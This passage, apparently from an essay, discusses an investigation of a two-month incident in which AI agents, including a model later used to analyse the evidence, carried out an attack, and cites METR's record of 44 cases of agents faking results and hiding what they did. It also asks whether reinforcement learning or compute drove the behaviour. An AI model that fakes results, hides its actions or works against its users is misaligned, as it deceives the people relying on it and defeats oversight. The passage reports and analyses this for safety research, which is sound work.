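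In Cotra's personal judgment, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with those of six months earlier. Her team also worked under serious limits. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to one week of the two-month episode. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no cases of it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. Wijk also said the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own explanations too readily.

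It was not an isolated case. In May 2026, METR had already described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and trying to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models, so the problem is unlikely to come from one company's mistake. But a list of incidents does not show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the tasks they completed honestly.

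This evidence doesn't separate the effect of compute from the effect of training. Weaker models could not have sustained such an attack, so capability, which depends partly on compute, was necessary. The aim of the attack seems to have come more from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whatever the scorer accepts, and from a test that included impossible problems. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way, and models of one size in several ways, and put them all in the same situation. As a first step, companies could let outside experts run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data, as METR has asked.

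Much of the answer to the +12 question depends on how developers would use the compute. A huge text predictor with a little fine-tuning would have had less practice at pursuing a score than the agents of 2026, while a system like OmegaStar, which is trained to win thousands of games, would have had far more.
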